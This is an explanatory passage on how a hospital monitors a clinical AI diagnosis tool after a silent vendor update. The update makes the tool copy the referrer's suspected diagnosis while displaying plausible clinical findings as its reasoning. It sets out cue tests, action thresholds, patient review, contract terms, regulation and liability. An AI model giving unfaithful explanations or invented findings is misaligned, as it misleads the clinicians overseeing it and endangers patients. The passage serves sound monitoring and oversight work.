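Suppose the vendor updates the PE tool's model without telling the hospital. The hospital runs its fixed set of paired cases every two weeks, and in the latest run, adding "?PE" to the referral changes 70 of 180 diagnoses to PE, up from 45 in the previous run. The committee had accepted the rate of 45 in 180 at launch, provided that physicians did not treat the tool as a second opinion on referred patients.

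To confirm the signal, the reviewers first check the log to see whether the hospital changed the standing instructions, the settings or the way the software retrieves documents. They then repeat the test on 100 previously unused archived cases. The tool diagnoses all of them as something other than PE when the referral names no suspected diagnosis. When the reviewers add "?PE" to the referral, the tool changes its diagnosis to PE in 38 cases. A result that high would be very unlikely if the true rate were still 25%.

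That afternoon, the owner hides the tool's diagnosis for every patient whose referral names a suspected disease. Staff get a short message explaining that the diagnosis is hidden because the tool has become more likely to repeat the referring doctor's guess.

The reviewers next look for what causes the copying. Of the 100 new cases, 60 arrived on a regional electronic form with a "suspected diagnosis" box at the top, and 40 arrived as ordinary letters. The cue changed 31 of the 60 diagnoses (52%) but only 7 of the 40 (18%). Patients referred on the form might differ from the others, so the reviewers rerun the same 60 cases with "?PE" moved from the box to the end of the text. This time the cue changes only 11 diagnoses. The patients are the same in both runs, so the box is probably responsible. The owner can narrow the restriction to patients referred on the form.

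The hospital then has to find the patients whom the fault may have affected. The previous run was normal, so the search covers the 120 patients who arrived on the form in the two weeks since then. It should not be limited to patients with a doubtful diagnosis of PE. If the tool copies whatever is in the box, it may also have repeated "?pneumonia" for a patient with a clot in the lung, which is a more dangerous mistake.

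| | Form suspected PE | Form suspected another disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | 80 |
| Tool repeated the suspected diagnosis | 30 | 65 |
| A scan or other test has since settled the diagnosis | 26 | 50 |
| Records to review urgently | 4 | 15 |

A physician reads the 15 records first and calls back anyone who may have an untreated clot. The other four patients may be taking blood thinners they do not need. The remaining records can wait a few days, although the hospital should still check whether a wrong diagnosis delayed anyone's treatment. If the review finds that the tool contributed to harm, someone has to tell the patient. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes that hospitals set procedures in advance for investigating incidents, informing patients and offering redress.

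Meanwhile, the owner sends the vendor the paired cases with the patients' identities removed, the dates of the two runs and the change in the rate. The vendor can rerun these cases itself, which makes the report harder to dismiss than a complaint that the tool "seems less reliable". The hospital also reports the fault to ECRI, which invites reports even of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient.

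The vendor may take months to supply a corrected model. In the meantime, the hospital could have its own software empty the box containing the referring doctor's guess before the form reaches the model. It must then retest accuracy as well as copying, because referring doctors are usually right and removing their guesses could make the model less accurate. If accuracy on the archived cases fell from 84% to 81%, the committee would have to decide whether a more independent opinion was worth losing three percentage points. It might well be, since the physician can still read the box.

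The committee should record the evidence, who made each decision, the patients reviewed, the vendor's reply and the date of the next test, even if it decides to do nothing. If the copying gets worse in six months, the hospital will want to know whether earlier committee members saw it and why they accepted it.

### Fixing the thresholds in advance

After an alarm, the people who bought the tool will have reasons to wait for more data, and those who never liked it will have reasons to switch it off. The hospital can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on the thresholds before launch. The thresholds for the PE tool might look like this.

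| Finding | Action | Who can order it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "?PE" changes at least 60 of the 180 paired diagnoses | Repeat the test on 100 new cases | Reviewers | Two working days |
| At least 35 of the 100 change | Restrict the tool and review affected patients | Clinical owner | Same day |
| At least 60 of the 100 change, or the fault has seriously harmed a patient | Suspend the tool | Committee chair or duty manager | At once |
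| After a fix, no more than 25 of 100 change and accuracy is at most three points lower | Return the tool to full use | Full committee | Next meeting |

A tool that still copied in 39% of such cases would pass the last test less than 1% of the time. The levels are judgements. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists which measures should trigger action as an open research question. A hospital therefore can't take these numbers from a standard, and it should revise them if alarms come too late or too often.

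Invented findings need different thresholds. One note recording an examination that never took place might justify reading 50 more notes, while one invented drug allergy that changed a patient's treatment might justify suspending the scribe.

### What to put in the contract

In this example, the hospital learned of the update from its own test. A contract could have required the vendor to give, say, 30 days' notice of any change to the model. The requirement should also cover changes to standing instructions and retrieval settings, since Duke's two-year search window shows that a tool can change while its model stays the same.

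Notice of a new version is of limited use if the hospital has to accept it the day it arrives. Version pinning lets the hospital stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. Model developers retire old versions, so a vendor that builds on someone else's model cannot offer pinning indefinitely, but it could promise an overlap of a month or two. During that time, the hospital could also return to the old version if the new one failed.

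The hospital needs searchable logs of the full input, retrieved documents, output and version for every case. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, makes the legal case for this, arguing that if nobody can reconstruct which version ran, what it produced and how much uncertainty it displayed, neither an internal review nor a court can determine what caused the harm. The article also calls for mandatory revalidation after material updates.

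The contract should cover reasoning output separately. Major developers withhold the raw chain of thought, so the vendor may not have it. A hospital can still require the vendor to pass on any reasoning summary it receives and to state whether a displayed explanation is that summary or text generated after the answer.

The contract should also permit the hospital to test the tool. Cue tests and removal tests send altered records to the tool hundreds of times, which might breach a limit on automated use or run up a large bill. The hospital should ask for a test copy that behaves like the live system, and for the right to share its test results with other hospitals and safety organisations.

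Some contracts also contain indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's new liability framework targets vendors' use of these clauses. A hospital that signs one without reading it closely could end up paying for a fault it could not have prevented.

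### What the rules require

None of the rules and guidance described below requires a hospital to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the answer. Several require or recommend monitoring, and a few concern explanations.

The most detailed legal duties are in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which covers organisations that use high-risk AI. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) lists the main ones for hospitals: follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately to the provider and the authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. A hospital may want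 to keep its logs for much longer, because patients can bring claims years later.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images and must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, among other conditions. The review condition is probably the closest US federal law comes to a rule about explanations in clinical AI. But a vendor could arguably meet it with a tool that copies a diagnosis from "?PE" (shorthand for suspected pulmonary embolism) and displays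 leg swelling and a raised D-dimer as the basis.

A tool outside the FDA's rules depends largely on the hospital's own checks. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used as decision support without FDA clearance. In an external validation study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

FDA clearance doesn't remove the need for local monitoring either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Vendors usually get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one (TechTarget, *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*). The FDA has also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes possible ways to monitor them on the market. The paper creates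 no duties, and the FDA took comments on it until 19 October 2026.

States are legislating faster. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has enacted a law, due to take effect in January 2027, requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI. A hospital could technically comply with such a law by letting physicians overrule the PE tool, but their judgement would be less independent than it looked if they did not know that the tool was repeating the referral.

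Professional guidance is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance in September 2025 that recommends continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events, but not tests of faithfulness. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates adopted a more relevant policy. According to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, the association will help create standards for evidence attribution, validation and explainability in decision-support tools, and will press for audits when a model changes significantly. Evidence attribution concerns the sources behind a recommendation, so a standard for it would probably test whether those sources support the recommendation. A standard for explainability could include faithfulness.

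### Reporting and liability

Hospitals that find a fault can help others by reporting it. ECRI has run a free, confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a route for suspected AI errors. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

Such reports can reveal a new kind of fault but not how common it is. About half of patient safety events go unreported, according to figures from a US government inspector cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). Silent copying from a referral is probably reported even less often, because the clinician sees nothing wrong.

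Courts and legislators have not settled who pays when an AI contributes to harm. In late October 2026, the AMA proposed a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Its central argument, as Vaidya (2026) describes it in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment. That argument is strong for the PE tool, since a physician who sees one patient cannot detect the copying. But the AMA represents physicians, and vendors would presumably divide the responsibility differently.

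NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, a position its delegates took on 9 November. The delegates also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a separate AMA framework, from October, for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The framework ties each party's accountability to its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a hospital that discovers the copying takes on more responsibility for it. Ignorance would still be a weak defence, because the hospital controls where it uses the tool and could have prevented the harm, so a lawyer would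 be wrong to advise against testing. But because knowledge adds responsibility, a hospital should not run tests unless it is prepared to act on the results.

### Whether a small hospital can afford it

If two physicians each spend ten minutes per output on 200 outputs a month, reviewing one tool takes about 67 hours a month. Reviewing all 70 of Inova's features would take about 4,700 hours a month, or the full working time of 29 people. Even a large health system has to concentrate on the tools that could do the most harm, as Mount Sinai's laboratory does.

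A small hospital also has too few patients to check the model quickly. If it sees 40 people with suspected PE a month, it will need five months to collect 200 outputs, however much it spends, and the vendor may have updated the model twice by then.

Shared services can help with both problems. Ten such hospitals using the same tool would together produce 400 outputs a month. They could pay one team to maintain the paired cases, rerun them after each update and read the explanations that changed. They could also negotiate with the vendor together, which might get them contract terms that none could get alone.

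ECRI is setting up a national service that will do part of this work. In December 2026, it announced an FDA contract to track how AI-enabled devices perform in US hospitals (ECRI, 2026). It will analyse 12 months of data, test selected devices in its laboratory and publish a free monitoring tool. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so if the year of data starts after that, the full analysis will not be ready before spring 2028. Because the contract covers medical devices, it may exclude many language-model tools, and ECRI mentions performance but not explanations in its announcement.

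Pooling also has a limit, because a central team can miss problems with local forms. A team that tested the PE tool only with ordinary letters would have found an 18% rate of copying and missed the 52% rate on the regional form. Each hospital would still have to keep its own log, supply examples of its own forms and templates, review a small sample of its own outputs, and name someone who can switch the tool off. This work might take a physician a few hours a month for one high-risk tool.

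A hospital that can't spare those hours should not use AI to diagnose pulmonary embolism. It could still use AI for tasks where staff can quickly check every output, such as finding a past test result and showing it next to the original entry.
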